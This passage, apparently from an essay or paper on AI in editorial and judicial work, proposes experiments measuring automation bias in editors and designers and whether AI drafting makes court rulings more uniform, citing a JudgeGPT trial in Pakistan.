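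For example, researchers could give magazine editors AI-written articles that contain a wrong date, an invented quotation and a paragraph copied from a published book. They would count the planted faults that each editor removed and the correct statements that each editor changed to incorrect ones. Telling half the editors that a colleague wrote the draft would show whether people check AI text differently. A third group could research and write the same articles without AI, to show how many errors would have appeared anyway. With short factual questions, researchers could also use the reliance measures used in medicine.

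Rights errors are harder to score because people can disagree about whether a passage infringes copyright. Researchers could start with word-for-word copying. In a similar test for designers, the brief could forbid a feature that appears in the AI's images. Any sketch that copied the feature would then contain a clear error, so researchers could separate automation bias from harmless borrowing.

Courts could borrow the idea of human planning by having a judge write down the outcome and the main reasons before an AI drafts the ruling. In Li and colleagues' experiment, a human plan preserved more variety than a human first draft, even after several rounds of AI writing. It is unknown whether a judge's reasoning would survive as well, but researchers could test this by having lawyers compare the judge's outline with the finished ruling.

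Courts could also measure whether AI makes rulings more alike, which worries both the CJEU and Victoria Sharp. Several judges would write rulings in the same closed cases, some from an AI draft and some without one, and researchers would apply Nguyen and colleagues' measure to each group. The measure works for outcomes as well as text. If rulings with the same result count as identical and all others count as completely different, it gives the chance that two randomly chosen rulings have different results. That chance was about 45% for two magistrates with similar cases in Harris County.

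Many people would want court rulings to vary less, because similar defendants should get similar results. Researchers would therefore have to measure how alike rulings are separately for similar cases and for different ones. If AI made rulings in similar cases more alike, the court would be more consistent, but if it also did so in very different cases, judges might be paying less attention to the facts.

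Paraphrasing can also make two works with the same content score as different on text-based measures. Lawyers would need to compare the arguments in the rulings as well as the wording.

Such a study should also include courts where most judges use the tool. In a typical district in the Pakistani trial, about a fifth of judges had JudgeGPT and the training to use it. If an AI-assisted ruling differs from an unaided one as much as two unaided rulings differ from each other, the loss of variety grows with the square of the share of judges using the tool. With a fifth of judges using it, the loss would be only 4% of what it would be if all of them did, and a trial could easily miss it.
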